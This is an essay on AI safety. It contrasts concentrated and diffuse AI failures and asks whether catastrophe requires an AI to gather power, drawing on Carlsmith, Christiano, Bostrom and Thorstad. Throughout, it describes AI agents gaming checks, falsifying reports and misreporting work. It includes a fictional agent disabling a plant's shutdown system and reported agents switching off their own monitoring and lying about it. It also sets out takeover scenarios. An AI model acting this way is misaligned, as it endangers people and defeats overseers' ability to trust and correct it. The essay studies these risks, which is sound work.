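# Concentrated and diffuse AI failures, and whether catastrophe needs accumulated power

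## What separates a concentrated failure from a diffuse one?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is misaligned when it works towards results that its developers or users did not intend. A *diffuse failure* is serious harm that requires many misaligned actions over time, each with a small effect. A *concentrated failure* is serious and irreversible harm that an AI causes in so few actions, or so quickly, that the harm is done before anyone corrects it. The term "concentrated failure" comes from writing on auditing AI actions.

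Some researchers expect the unwanted motivations of AI systems to come and go with the situation. A common *optimistic argument* is that such motivations cannot produce a catastrophe because they cannot sustain the pursuit of power across situations. This may be right about concentrated failures but irrelevant to diffuse ones.

### Misalignment and drives

An AI can be misaligned without malice or even a plan. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, uses "aligned" in an everyday sense to mean that the AI is genuinely trying to do what it is supposed to do, for instance by following a reasonable reading of its instructions. An AI that tries to fix a program and fails for lack of skill is still aligned in this sense, but one that fails and then presents the result as a success is not. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice,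 and the post concedes that many of its examples could come partly from lack of ability.

A *drive* is a motivation that pushes an AI's behaviour towards a certain kind of result. If circumstances change so that a different action would bring about that result, the AI tends to switch to that action. The term is shorthand for this pattern and doesn't imply that the AI has feelings.

A *context-bound drive* is an unwanted motivation that is active in an AI only in certain situations. In 2022, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed a similar idea about people, called shard theory, in which human values are "sets of contextually activated heuristics" that experience builds up piece by piece. *Shard Theory*, a later summary, points out that the same might apply to AI, because developers often train AI by reinforcement, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward.

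The essay *AI agents have contextual utility functions* gives a more exact version. A utility function assigns a number to every possible state of the world, with higher numbers for states the agent prefers. If the agent has one constant aim, the number depends only on the state, written U(s). If its wants are contextual, the number also depends on the context c in which the agent judges the state, written U(s, c). Such an agent may want X in context A and Y in context B. An AI that wants the same hundred things in every situation has a constant aim in this sense, just as much as one that only ever wants paperclips.

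Good behaviour over a long period does not reveal whether an AI has a constant aim or a context-bound drive. An AI with a constant aim may do honest work for a year because that keeps it in place until an opportunity arrives, in which case the aim is already shaping its behaviour. An AI with a context-bound drive may do the same work because nothing has triggered the drive, which has had no effect on its behaviour during that year.

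### One company, two accidents

Ostrand is an imaginary company that runs chemical plants and uses thousands of AI agents. These are AI systems that carry out tasks with many steps on their own by running programs, editing files and sending messages. Their developer trained them on tasks that counted as finished once a set of automatic checks passed, and this left them with a drive to make checks pass. The drive is mostly harmless because the usual way to make a check pass is to do the work properly.

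Some of the agents write inspection reports. The reporting software rejects any form with a reading slightly outside the permitted range, so the agents have learned to round the number, use the better of two measurements, or list a bad sensor as already under repair. Each report hides one small fault. After six years the plants have tens of thousands of unrepaired faults, and during one cold winter tanks and valves start to fail at site after site. This is a diffuse failure, because the outcome would have been much the same if any one report had been honest. At any time in those six years, anyone who noticed the pattern could still have corrected it.

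Another agent has to install a software update at a single plant. The final check keeps failing because an automatic shutdown system trips during the test. The agent switches the shutdown system off, the check passes, and it closes the task. That night the pressure surges, nothing stops it, and the explosion kills people in the town next door. This is a concentrated failure, and it took one action and a few hours.

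The same drive contributes to both accidents, and the agent at the plant is no more ambitious than the agents that write reports. But it happened to be at a *critical juncture*, a situation in which one decision or a few can change the outcome greatly and irreversibly. It also had access to the shutdown system, which Ostrand had provided. That access was *granted power*, meaning authority or access that people give an AI when they deploy it. The agent had no *gathered power*, which is the resources, access or influence an AI acquires over time by its own actions.

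Both accidents have milder counterparts among real systems. A Redwood Research post describes AIs that oversell their work, play down problems and stop early while claiming to have finished, mostly on large tasks whose results are hard to check. When an AI reviewer pointed out missing work, the AI often replied that the gap was a documented limitation or a matter for the future, and the reviewer often accepted this. The post draws on one researcher's experience, chiefly with two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6), on tasks difficult enough that the behaviour probably appears more often than in ordinary use, and it gives no rate. The researcher has not observed clear, deliberate lies, and suspects "a kludge of motivations" that did well in training rather than a single goal. The researcher also puts the chance at about 70% that these particular habits will be much reduced within a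 year, but expects similar ones to persist where checking is hardest.

The nearest parallel to the agent at the plant comes from October 2026. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), an agent at the AI company OpenAI switched off automatic alerts to the security team while working on a repair. It had earlier been told not to send messages during a search of the company's chat history, and it treated this instruction as a reason to suppress the alerts. A second agent, whose task was to migrate a program, removed the program's monitoring to match a reference version, then told the user it had not removed it. Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards and had read routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. ABC News reports no damage from either incident. OpenAI says it has no "satisfying explanation" yet, so although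 these agents acted similarly to Ostrand's agent, their motives may have been different.

### Number, speed and reversibility

Diffuse and concentrated failures are the ends of a scale, and most imaginable accidents fall somewhere between them. Three features happen to go together in the two Ostrand accidents but can vary independently: how many actions the harm took, how quickly it came, and whether anyone could reverse it.

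If ten thousand agents approve the same unsafe valve setting within an hour, the damage is complete before a manager has read the first approval, even though no single approval matters much. By the definition above, this is a concentrated failure, because speed alone leaves no room for correction. If one agent instead changes a line in a maintenance schedule, so that a seal due for replacement every two years stays in place for twenty, people have years to notice. For practical purposes, that failure is closer to the diffuse end, even though it came from a single action. The speed of a failure also doesn't determine whether it can be reversed. An agent can wipe a company's records in a second, but if a backup exists, the company loses only an afternoon. Solvent that drips slowly into the groundwater from thousands of badly inspected joints may be impossible to remove.

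Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, offers a single measure for these features in *Low stakes alignment*. He calls a situation *low-stakes* if "we care very little about any small number of decisions" and only the average behaviour over long periods matters, where "long" means much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain the AI. His formal version multiplies ρ, the largest difference that one decision can make to the final outcome, by k, the number of decisions the AI makes before retraining takes effect. The product, ρk, is the total damage that the AI can do before it changes, and the stakes are low when ρk is small compared with everything at stake.

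Suppose Ostrand's agents write 1,000 reports a day, each report can do at most $200 of damage, and the company needs 30 days to notice a problem and retrain. Then k is 30,000 decisions and ρk is $6 million, which a large company can absorb. If Ostrand needs ten years to notice, k is 3.65 million and ρk is $730 million, though the agents and their reports are the same. For the agent that can switch off the shutdown system, faster retraining hardly helps, because a single decision can destroy a plant and part of a town, and ρ is the size of that loss.

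Reversibility affects ρ because Christiano measures the value of a decision on the assumption that the AI behaves well ever after. If people can repair a mistake, as with the wiped records, only the work of repairing it counts, which is little. The harm from a mistake they cannot repair, such as the poisoned groundwater, counts in full and is therefore much larger.

Even when each decision has low stakes, a situation can deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces" if people cannot understand the pieces, as *Low stakes alignment* notes. ρ can also change. A rounded reading that costs $200 in a sound plant may let a tank burst in a plant with six years of hidden corrosion. A diffuse failure can therefore create the critical juncture at which a small event does great harm. This resembles the "accumulative" risks described in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024), which wear society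 down until a trigger brings collapse, as opposed to "decisive" risks, which strike suddenly.

### Whether the actions serve one aim

Whether the actions serve one aim matters as much for the optimistic argument as how many there are. Actions serve one aim when the AI chooses each of them at least partly because it contributes to the same further result. Ostrand's reports do not meet this test, because each agent makes its own check pass and gains nothing from the faults other agents have hidden. The errors pile up because they lean the same way, towards "passed", but this can happen without a shared aim, just as many drivers can go slightly over the speed limit without carrying out a plan.

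The same reports would be a different kind of failure if the agents were hiding faults to gain control of the company. Healthy-looking plants would free up money for more computers, which the agents would use to run more copies of themselves as a step towards that control. A reader could not tell from any one report which motive the agents had, but their behaviour would differ when circumstances changed. If Ostrand dropped the automatic check, agents driven only to pass checks would have no reason left to hide faults, while agents that wanted control would look for another way to get it.

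Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* similarly distinguishes two kinds of AI. A "classic schemer" is an intelligent adversary with unified motivations that it can only satisfy by controlling the whole world's resources. A "fitness-seeker" wants what training and selection favour, such as reward on the present task, rather than a long-term outcome in the world. Separate running copies of a fitness-seeker generally have no common goal, since each cares about the reward for its own current actions. Partly for this reason, Redwood Research considers fitness-seekers notably safer than classic schemers, but it still holds that they risk some of the same catastrophic outcomes.

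There are four routes to a catastrophe, depending on the number of actions and whether they have a common aim. The table is original analysis, not an established classification.

| | The actions serve one aim | The actions serve no common aim |
|---|---|---|
| **Many actions** | **Gathering power.** Agents at Ostrand falsify reports, divert money and win access, each step for the sake of later control. | **Harms that add up.** Agents hide small faults to make their own checks pass, until the plants fail. |
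| **Few actions** | **A planned seizure.** An AI that already runs every plant works honestly until it can lock the staff out, and then does so. | **A local drive at a critical juncture.** One agent switches off a shutdown system to finish an update. |

A planned seizure takes few misaligned actions only if the AI already has most of what it needs. If people have given it wide authority, it may only need to wait. Otherwise it has to gather power first, and the seizure is the last step of a long effort. The two cells on the left can therefore be stages of the same failure. So can the cells on the right, when accumulated faults leave a plant in a state where one agent's shortcut destroys it.

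Context-bound drives fit most naturally on the right side of the table. A drive that is active only while a check is failing gives an agent no reason to prepare for next year once the check has passed. It is an open question whether many such drives could together work like a single aim, and so belong on the left.

### Two levels of severity

"Catastrophe" can mean outcomes of very different sizes, and an argument that rules out one size may not rule out another. A *recoverable disaster* is very large, on the scale of a major war or a severe pandemic, but people remain in charge afterwards and can rebuild. Much of the harm is irreversible for those who suffer it, above all for the dead, but a concentrated failure can still be recoverable for humanity as a whole. Both accidents at Ostrand are far smaller than this.

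The graver level is extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. This is close to what Kasirzadeh, following the philosopher Toby Ord, calls existential risk, meaning outcomes that would bring about human extinction or "an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive". That wording also covers a permanent collapse of civilisation, even if no AI rules the survivors. Such a collapse also belongs at the graver level, because the survivors would have permanently lost the ability to steer their future.

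If people survive under an AI's rule, their loss of control is permanent only if something keeps them from taking it back, which seems to require sustained effort. Extinction is permanent once it happens, whether or not any AI still has goals.

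## Must an AI gather power before it can cause a catastrophe?

A well-known argument that AI could permanently end human control of the future runs through the pursuit of power. Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, divided the argument into six premises, each of which assumes the ones before it. By 2070:

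1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems will also make and carry out plans, and will understand what they could do with power over people.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways, whatever inputs they meet, than to build systems that would do so but still look attractive to deploy.
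4. Some deployed systems will meet inputs on which they seek power in unintended and high-impact ways, for instance by doing more than $1 trillion of damage between them.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow, in aggregate, until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. This disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

Power-seeking first appears in premise 3 as a tendency, then in premise 4 as actual behaviour, and in premise 5 it grows into the full disempowerment of humanity. Carlsmith put the chance that all six premises hold at about 5%, an estimate he called "highly-unstable", and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022.

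Premises 3 and 4 concern what a system does on particular inputs. An AI that sought power in only one kind of situation could satisfy both, so context-bound drives do not contradict them. The optimistic argument applies mainly to premise 5, which requires separate episodes of power-seeking to add up to something permanent.

Carlsmith distinguishes ordinary accidents from the harm he has in mind, in which an AI that seeks power would work against the people trying to contain it. Contamination from a nuclear meltdown is hard to clean up, but it has no aim of spreading. By this standard, both accidents at Ostrand caused passive damage. He also calls his subject "a very specific type of worry" and accepts that AI could cause existential catastrophe in other ways, so refuting his six premises would rule out only the one he describes.

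### Why power is useful for almost any goal

The argument rests on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same things because those things are useful for many goals. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined them as things that raise the chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". Survival is the simplest example, because an AI that wants to fetch coffee can't do it after someone switches it off. Money, information and computing power are other examples.

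Tarsney (2025) gives a more exact version in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, which models a choice as a fork in a tree. Each branch leads to further choices and chance events, and each strategy for dealing with them produces a lottery, which assigns a probability to every possible final outcome. One branch gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and some extra ones. Tarsney then works out which branch an agent is likely to choose if its goal is drawn at random, in a way that favours no outcome in advance.

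Suppose an agent at Ostrand can have a login for the northern plant alone or one for both the northern and southern plants. The wider login allows everything that the narrower one does. If the agent's goal concerns only the northern plant, it has no reason to prefer either, and if the goal involves the southern plant, it may prefer the wider one. Since no goal favours the narrower login, an agent with a random goal is more likely than not to take the wider one. Tarsney also proves a stronger result for cases where extra power widens the agent's options in every direction, as more money might in an idealised case. In those cases, the agent chooses more power with probability 1 and would accept some small risk to get it.

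The theory predicts much less when the agent must choose between a login for the north and a login for the south. If the two offer equivalent options, an agent with a random goal is equally likely to take either. Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so we often can't rank them by power without knowing what the agent wants. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is a better guide to agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

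His proofs also assume that the agent is certain its goals will stay the same, which fits context-bound drives poorly. If what an agent wants next week depends on its situation then, the power it gathers today may end up serving a goal it does not have now.

### What an AI needs before it tries to take over

Carlsmith came to think that he had left instrumental convergence "too amorphous" in his earlier work. In a February 2025 essay that builds on his 2024 post *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, he describes three groups of conditions that an AI would normally have to meet before it sought power dangerously.

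The *agency prerequisites* are that the AI can make plans, that its plans drive its behaviour, and that its later behaviour is consistent enough to carry them out. It must also consider a *rogue option*, which is a plan to gain or keep power in ways that people did not intend. The *motivation prerequisites* are that the AI cares at least a little about some outcome in the world, over a long enough period to win the power and then use it. The *incentive prerequisites* are that going rogue looks better to the AI, all things considered, than its best alternative.

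Carlsmith illustrates the incentives with an employee who could steal $10 million by hacking her company's payment system and would then have to live on the run. Her decision depends on her chance of success and on four attitudes:

- *satisfaction*, S: how much she values carrying on with her normal life;
- *ambition*, A: how much she values having the money in those circumstances;
- *inhibition*, I: how much she dislikes the lying and stealing that it takes;
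- *failure aversion*, F: how bad it would be for her to try and fail.

He gives no formula, but the expected-value reasoning he assumes implies roughly that she steals if p(A − I) − (1 − p)F is greater than S, where p is the probability of success. Suppose that S is 60, A is 100, I is 20 and F is 200. At even odds, stealing is worth 40 − 100, or −60, so she doesn't steal. If she is 99% sure of success, stealing is worth about 77, so she steals, although her character is the same.

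The older literature on AI risk mostly considered an AI with a *decisive strategic advantage*, a position from which it could take control of the world. Bostrom describes this as having advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Carlsmith adds a stronger assumption, that takeover is extremely easy and that many different paths lead to it. Under this assumption, failure aversion hardly matters, because the AI will almost certainly succeed. Inhibition also matters less, because an AI that refuses to lie or kill can look for a path that requires neither, at least as it understands those words. The decision then depends on comparing A and S, and any slight advantage from being in control is enough to tip it.

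In an example from Bostrom, an AI whose only task is to make one paperclip takes over the world so that it can check, again and again, that the paperclip exists. This makes sense only on the assumption that takeover involves almost no effort or risk. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* points out that even a 1% chance that the attempt would get the AI shut down and its paperclip destroyed makes the plan much less attractive.

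An AI that could easily take over might still be better off not doing so. One commenter on the post argued that an AI with unusual goals could sell its labour and buy a vast number of paperclips, which might serve it better than a war, even one it would probably win. Another replied that takeover need not involve war, since AIs might persuade people to submit, or might lobby for laws that let AIs do lethal harm. The first commenter conceded that their own argument did not cover a peaceful transfer of control.

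Carlsmith expects AI developers to build systems that meet the agency and motivation prerequisites, or something close to them, because companies want AIs that can run long projects. He is less sure about the incentives. He finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent AI would have a decisive strategic advantage if capabilities rose very fast, but he notes that many slightly weaker AIs would already exist, and some of them would be guarding against it.

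For context-bound drives, the time requirement is the most important condition. In one of Carlsmith's examples, an AI has ten minutes left to finish a coding task. Extra computing power would help, but the AI may not have time to break into anything to get it. How long it needs depends on how much power it already has. If it can reach the systems it needs with a few commands, ten minutes may be plenty. A short-lived drive therefore gives good protection against takeover if the AI would first have to gather most of its power, but much weaker protection otherwise.

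### Is useful power the same as power pursued to catastrophe?

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues that discussions of instrumental convergence conflate three claims. *Goal Realization* is the claim that some things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. *Goal Pursuit* is the claim that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things. *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit* is the claim that these agents are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

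The case for existential risk depends on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, but Thorstad thinks its defenders have mostly supported Goal Realization. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Showing that an AI is misaligned does not establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit either, since an AI that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned but harmless. To be dangerous in that way, an AI would have to care far too little about people losing control, or care so much about something else that their loss hardly mattered to it.

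Thorstad also examines a theorem that Alex Turner and colleagues published in 2021. Roughly, it shows that under most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes, an agent does at least as well by moving to where it has more options. Shutdown leaves an agent with a single option forever, so most reward assignments favour avoiding it. Thorstad replies with a thought experiment called Dreamland, in which a large network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep, replaces the shutdown state. Agents can move around Dreamland freely but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward assignments favour going in. If real agents behaved that way, developers could easily contain them. But if sophisticated agents would see that Dreamland is hardly different from shutdown, counting options predicts their behaviour poorly.

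His underlying complaint is that nobody draws an AI's values at random. A person could help an old lady across the road, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. If the values they place on these four outcomes were shuffled, they would usually prefer one of the crimes, but a decent person does not avoid crime by luck. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* accepts a similar point, that most arrangements of car parts do not make a working car but this does not show whether a particular car will start. It calls it a "notably open empirical question" whether developers can select an AI's motives as reliably as carmakers arrange parts.

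Thorstad sought evidence that language models have sensible values by asking OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours in order to cure cancer faster. The model refused and gave good moral reasons. This shows that it could recognise what was wrong with the plan, but it is weaker evidence of how an AI acts partway through a task. The OpenAI agents that weakened their own monitoring in 2026 had considered whether to keep it. However, those lapses fell far short of pursuing world control, so they hardly refute him.

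The best reply to Thorstad comes from Carlsmith's analysis of easy takeover, published before the 2026 paper but after Thorstad had made similar criticisms. A scruple like the one against robbing banks rules out only one path. Some people who would never rob a bank would keep quiet if the bank paid them too much by mistake. If an AI has thousands of paths to power, its scruples have to rule out all of them.

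This reply works less well if the AI dislikes the result itself. An AI that strongly valued people's control over their own future would place a low value on having taken over, however easily it could do so. Thorstad's objection is therefore strong against the inference that because power is useful to an AI, the AI would pursue it to the point of catastrophe. The reply restores that inference only for AIs that could take over very easily and do not much mind the outcome.

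Even if Thorstad is entirely right, his conclusion concerns only what AIs are likely to pursue. The Ostrand agent that switched off the shutdown system was trying to get a check to pass, so even complete restraint about seeking power would not have saved the town.

### Power that an AI does not have to gather

An AI can do great damage with power it has gathered, with power it has been given, or through *leverage*, a weak point in the world that lets an actor with little power do great damage.

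An AI that gathers power could cause either a recoverable catastrophe or a permanent one. It might steal money, break into computer networks and do enormous harm but still lose, in which case people would recover. To end human control for good, it would have to overcome everyone who resisted, probably including other AIs, and then hold on to power. For most of that time, it would need to keep following a plan as its situation changed. Context-bound drives are least likely to sustain such a plan, so the optimistic argument is strongest here.

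AIs need not gather power themselves if people grant it to them. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano describes a future in which AIs run factories and data centres, write most computer code, make most financial trades and would fight any war, all before anything has gone wrong. Few people understand the details of these activities, so AIs do most of the monitoring of other AIs. Christiano thinks that if all these systems wanted to disempower humanity, they would quite likely succeed. He believes this is true even of futures that turn out well. By contrast, he guessed that if every deep-learning system that existed at the time of his talk had turned on people at once, humanity would probably have been fine.

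Many AIs must also turn against people in the same period. Christiano suggests one way this could happen. An AI trained to produce results that people rate highly might learn to flatter them, then to write false logs, and then to tamper with a server to hide a mistake. At the extreme, AIs together disempower humanity, which ensures that nobody can ever lower their ratings. Catching and penalising small lapses might teach an AI to stop cheating or to cheat only where nobody will notice, and Christiano does not know which is more likely. Copies of one model, or models with similar training, could well develop the same flaw.

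A recoverable disaster requires much less than a permanent loss of control. One agent in charge of a power grid or a chemical store might cause such a disaster with a single decision. If every AI that ran the grid, the factories and the army stopped obeying for a day and then went back to work, the day might be terrible, but people would be in charge again afterwards. Control would be lost permanently only if the AIs kept refusing, or did something that day that left people unable to regain it. They would not need a shared plan. Carlsmith considers a case in which powerful AIs simply "go their own way" and stop working for the people who are supposed to instruct them, and he thinks the situation would look dire. People might also lose influence gradually while every AI kept doing its job.

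Leverage depends much less on the AI's authority. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, for beneficial technologies. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main example is an imaginary world in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. In reality a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make, but humanity could not have known this before doing the physics.

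Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing crimes, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and human motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. Bostrom thinks it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but that it is unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

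How much damage an actor can do may have little to do with how powerful the actor is. Bostrom imagines a team of five semi-skilled people working for a year. If they produce one bulky nuclear device, most cities will survive. If a team with the same skills and resources can produce a biological agent that can kill billions with a single release, civilisation will probably last only a few years before some group succeeds.

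Bostrom writes mainly about people, but his reasoning extends to AIs. If enough people can each destroy a city, somebody almost certainly will, even if any one person is very unlikely to want to. Similarly, if AI agents misuse a dangerous capability once in every million tasks, they will misuse it about ten times in ten million tasks, even if no agent gathers power first.

A catastrophe also doesn't require anyone to want the harm. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the reaction. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, scientists had correctly calculated that an explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom notes that human history would have ended that year if ignition had been possible and as easy to overlook as the lithium reaction.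 An AI that only wanted to get a safety calculation approved could make a mistake of this kind.

Bostrom sets the threshold for devastation at the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. People could recover from a disaster that only just met this threshold, though he also describes a version of the hypothesis that involves extinction. If a single act through leverage caused extinction, permanent loss of control would need no further step. If it left survivors, the loss would be permanent only if something stopped them from rebuilding, but this need not be an AI. In the world of easy nuclear weapons, knowledge of the bomb could outlast the collapse, and survivors could use it again as soon as they relearned how to make glass and electric current. Even if they forgot it, later physicists would rediscover it. Civilisation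 might therefore collapse repeatedly without anyone acting to prevent its recovery.

These cases are imaginary, and nobody has shown that today's world has a weak point where one act could cause extinction. Leverage also usually requires access to something, such as a laboratory or a supplier that will make DNA to order. Bostrom suggests leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers, which would put that weak point out of reach of most people and most AIs.

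Showing that an AI will not gather power therefore rules out a catastrophe only if the power it was given and the leverage within its reach are not enough to cause one. A single badly placed permission might be enough to cause a recoverable disaster. Permanent loss of control is harder to cause without gathering power, because something usually has to keep people from regaining control, though extinction and a self-repeating collapse are exceptions. An AI's motives alone cannot show whether it could cause a catastrophe without gathering power, because that also depends on what people have connected it to and how fragile those things are.

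## Why might context-bound drives fail to add up to a takeover?

An AI that has to gather its power before it can take control must keep at it for a long time. The optimistic argument starts from that requirement:

1. To take over, an AI has to carry out a long series of actions that serve one aim.
2. Context-bound drives change with the situation, so they do not hold an AI to one aim for long.
3. The actions that come from such drives therefore do not build on one another.

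If all this is right, an AI that has only context-bound drives will not take over. The numbered argument is a reconstruction, and some people who defend one of its premises do not accept the conclusion.

Redwood Research argues that an AI that wants reward only for its present task has little to gain from attempting a takeover if the task is short, because "it's hard to take over in a small number of actions". But it also expects that vastly superhuman AIs of this kind would pose an enormous risk.

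The second premise comes from Pope and Turner's shard theory. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a related point in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He criticises the hidden assumption that AI models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". He writes that Anthropic's researchers find models far more psychologically complex, with many humanlike motivations picked up from human writing. He does not infer that AI is safe, and he describes several other ways it could get out of control.

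The third premise is most explicit in the essay on contextual utility functions. An AI might plan to exterminate humanity and then, partway through, start wanting something else. It might gather money to make paperclips and end up content with the money. A takeover would make such changes more likely because each step would make the world less like the situations in which the AI was trained, and training does not determine what the AI wants in unfamiliar situations. The essay suggests that a superintelligent AI of this kind might have "close to net zero expected impact" on the universe. Its author still worries about autonomous weapons and about AI that helps a few people concentrate power.

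### Where the idea of local drives comes from

*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, illustrates the theory with friendship. When a person sees a friend smile, the brain's reward system responds. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to spend time with the friend or tell a joke. The result is a *shard*, a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in situations like the ones that produced it.

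A simpler shard makes a small child reach for a bright red disk in the middle of its view. If the disk is a lollipop, the reward makes the child more likely to reach the next time it sees one. The shard has no effect when no lollipop is in sight. Several shards can also be active at once and push toward different actions, so a baby may turn back and forth between a bottle of juice and an interesting adult. Two local goals taking turns would explain this behavior, which would look irrational if the baby had a single goal.

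The theory predicts that Ostrand's agents, which were rewarded when a check passed, will have a drive that is strong while a check is failing and weak or absent in other contexts.

In a podcast interview with Pope, Filan (2023) asked whether superhuman AI would look like "ruthless coherent utility optimization" or "a mishmash of contextually activated desires". The optimistic argument depends on the second description staying true as AIs become much more capable. Shard theory doesn't guarantee this, because according to *Shard Theory*, shards can link up and start responding to a wider range of situations, so a drive that starts out local may not stay local. The theory was also hard to test, at least in late 2022, when it had no exact definition of a shard and no procedure for finding one in a trained network.

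### Adding a context to the utility function

The essay's change from U(s) to U(s, c), where c is the context, affects what an agent will work towards. Let s be the state of the shutdown system at one of Ostrand's plants, either on or off. If an agent has a constant utility function that ranks "off" above "on", it has a reason to get the system switched off whatever else it is doing, even writing an email. If the ranking depends on context, "off" may score higher only while the system is making a check fail. The same agent might switch the system back on the next morning because a new check requires it.

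An agent whose wants depend on context can repeatedly undo its own progress. One of the essay's examples is an AI that makes paperclips until it has a certain number, destroys them, and then starts again. An agent with a constant aim would deliberately undo its progress only if it expected to gain by it.

One of the essay's reasons for expecting real AIs to have context-bound drives is a counting argument. An agent can give each of three outcomes a score from 1 to 10 in 1,000 ways. If the scores may differ between five contexts, there are 1,000⁵, or 10¹⁵, ways. Only 1,000 of these, or one in a trillion, give the same scores in every context. The fraction is far smaller with realistic numbers of outcomes and contexts. Since developers start from networks with random settings, the essay concludes that AIs begin with a heavy bias towards context-bound drives.

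I think the main weakness is easy to see with arithmetic.

A table of sums for the 100 pairs of single digits could assign any of 19 possible sums to each pair. Only one of the 19¹⁰⁰ possible tables is correct, yet a small network can learn it. A pattern can be extremely rare among all possible patterns and still be common among trained systems, if training rewards it or networks represent it easily. Thorstad's complaint that nobody draws an AI's values at random therefore applies to this argument as much as to the ones he was criticising. The count also classes an agent as contextual if its scores differ at all between contexts, so it includes an agent whose scores shift very slightly in one context out of five, though that agent would behave almost exactly like one with a constant aim.

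The essay's better argument is about training. Developers might reward two agents for travelling from A through B and C to D. The first wants D from the start and works out the route. The second wants B when it is at A, C when it is at B, and D when it is at C. Both take the same steps and earn the same reward, so training on this task gives the developers no reason to expect the first kind of agent. The essay adds that the second kind is simpler because it doesn't need to understand distant consequences.

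A series of local wants could plausibly be enough for an AI to complete a task that never changes, just as a driver can follow a fixed route by memorising "left at the church, right at the bridge". But when the bridge closes, the driver needs to know the destination to find another way. If developers train an AI on thousands of long tasks with changing obstacles, it would need a very long list of local wants, and wanting the final result may become the simpler solution. Training of this kind probably favours wants that last as long as a task, but it gives much less reason to expect wants that last longer.

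### Does it matter how many things an AI wants?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, denies that his argument assumes a single narrow goal. "The number of things It wants bears zero relevance to anything," he writes. He regards the paperclip maximiser as only the easiest case to explain.

Suppose an AI values a paperclip at two points and a staple at one. It still judges every action by one total, and more steel allows a higher total, so it has the same reason to acquire steel as an AI that wants only paperclips. Adding a hundred more products doesn't change this. A commenter on *On the Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz's response to Amodei, adds that if the value of each product levels off at a different rate, nearly all resources go to the one that levels off most slowly, which can make an AI with many goals look much like an AI with one.

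Yudkowsky's example is an effective reply to the claim that AIs are safe because they have many motives, and the essay on contextual utility functions accepts this point. But the example assumes those motives stay fixed, so it does not address the claim that they come and go.

Mowshowitz offers two broader replies. The first adds to instrumental convergence that power is especially useful to an agent that is unsure what its ultimate goal will be. People save money for wants they cannot yet foresee because they care now about how their later selves will fare, but a drive to pass today's check includes no such concern. The reply therefore works only for an AI that cares now about satisfying its future wants, whatever they turn out to be.

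His second reply is that psychological complexity is a way of coping with limitations, so it should fade as AIs become more capable. He sees the same change in people who become very good at something. The essay answers that intelligence and constancy are separate qualities. An agent that gets ice cream efficiently and then no longer wants it has changed its values. If an agent wants ice cream throughout but bungles the purchase, the failure is one of competence. Greater intelligence would help the second agent, but it wouldn't give the first a lasting desire for ice cream.

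This shows that a very capable AI could have shifting wants, but not that AI developers are likely to build one. Some evidence suggests otherwise. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues independently sampled language models' preferences and found that they were highly consistent with one another, more so in larger models. Stated preferences are only indirect evidence of what a model pursues during a long task, so the finding weakens the second premise without refuting it.

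### Why fitness-seekers may be safer

Fitness-seekers make the optimistic argument more concrete. Redwood Research uses the name for AIs with any of several related motivations. One might want high reward on its current task, another might want training to reinforce each of its actions, and a third might want developers to deploy it, whatever reward it gets.

Unlike a strictly context-bound drive, a desire for reward may be active in every situation, but the particular reward desired changes. An Ostrand agent that reports on tank 12 wants a good score for that report, and a second copy wants a good score for its report on tank 13. Both want "my reward", but work that helps one doesn't help the other. This supports the third premise almost as well as a change of motive would.

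Redwood Research gives three reasons why such AIs may be safer than a classic schemer. One is that they usually have little ambition. People can easily give many of them nearly everything they want, perhaps by recording a high score, so these AIs have no need to overthrow anyone. A schemer that wants the whole world's resources is much harder to bargain with.

Fitness-seeking AIs have no shared goal across instances, so one reward-seeking copy would report another if that earned it a reward. Many fitness-seekers would also not care what happens years from now, so they would have little reason to sabotage safety measures for the benefit of later AIs.

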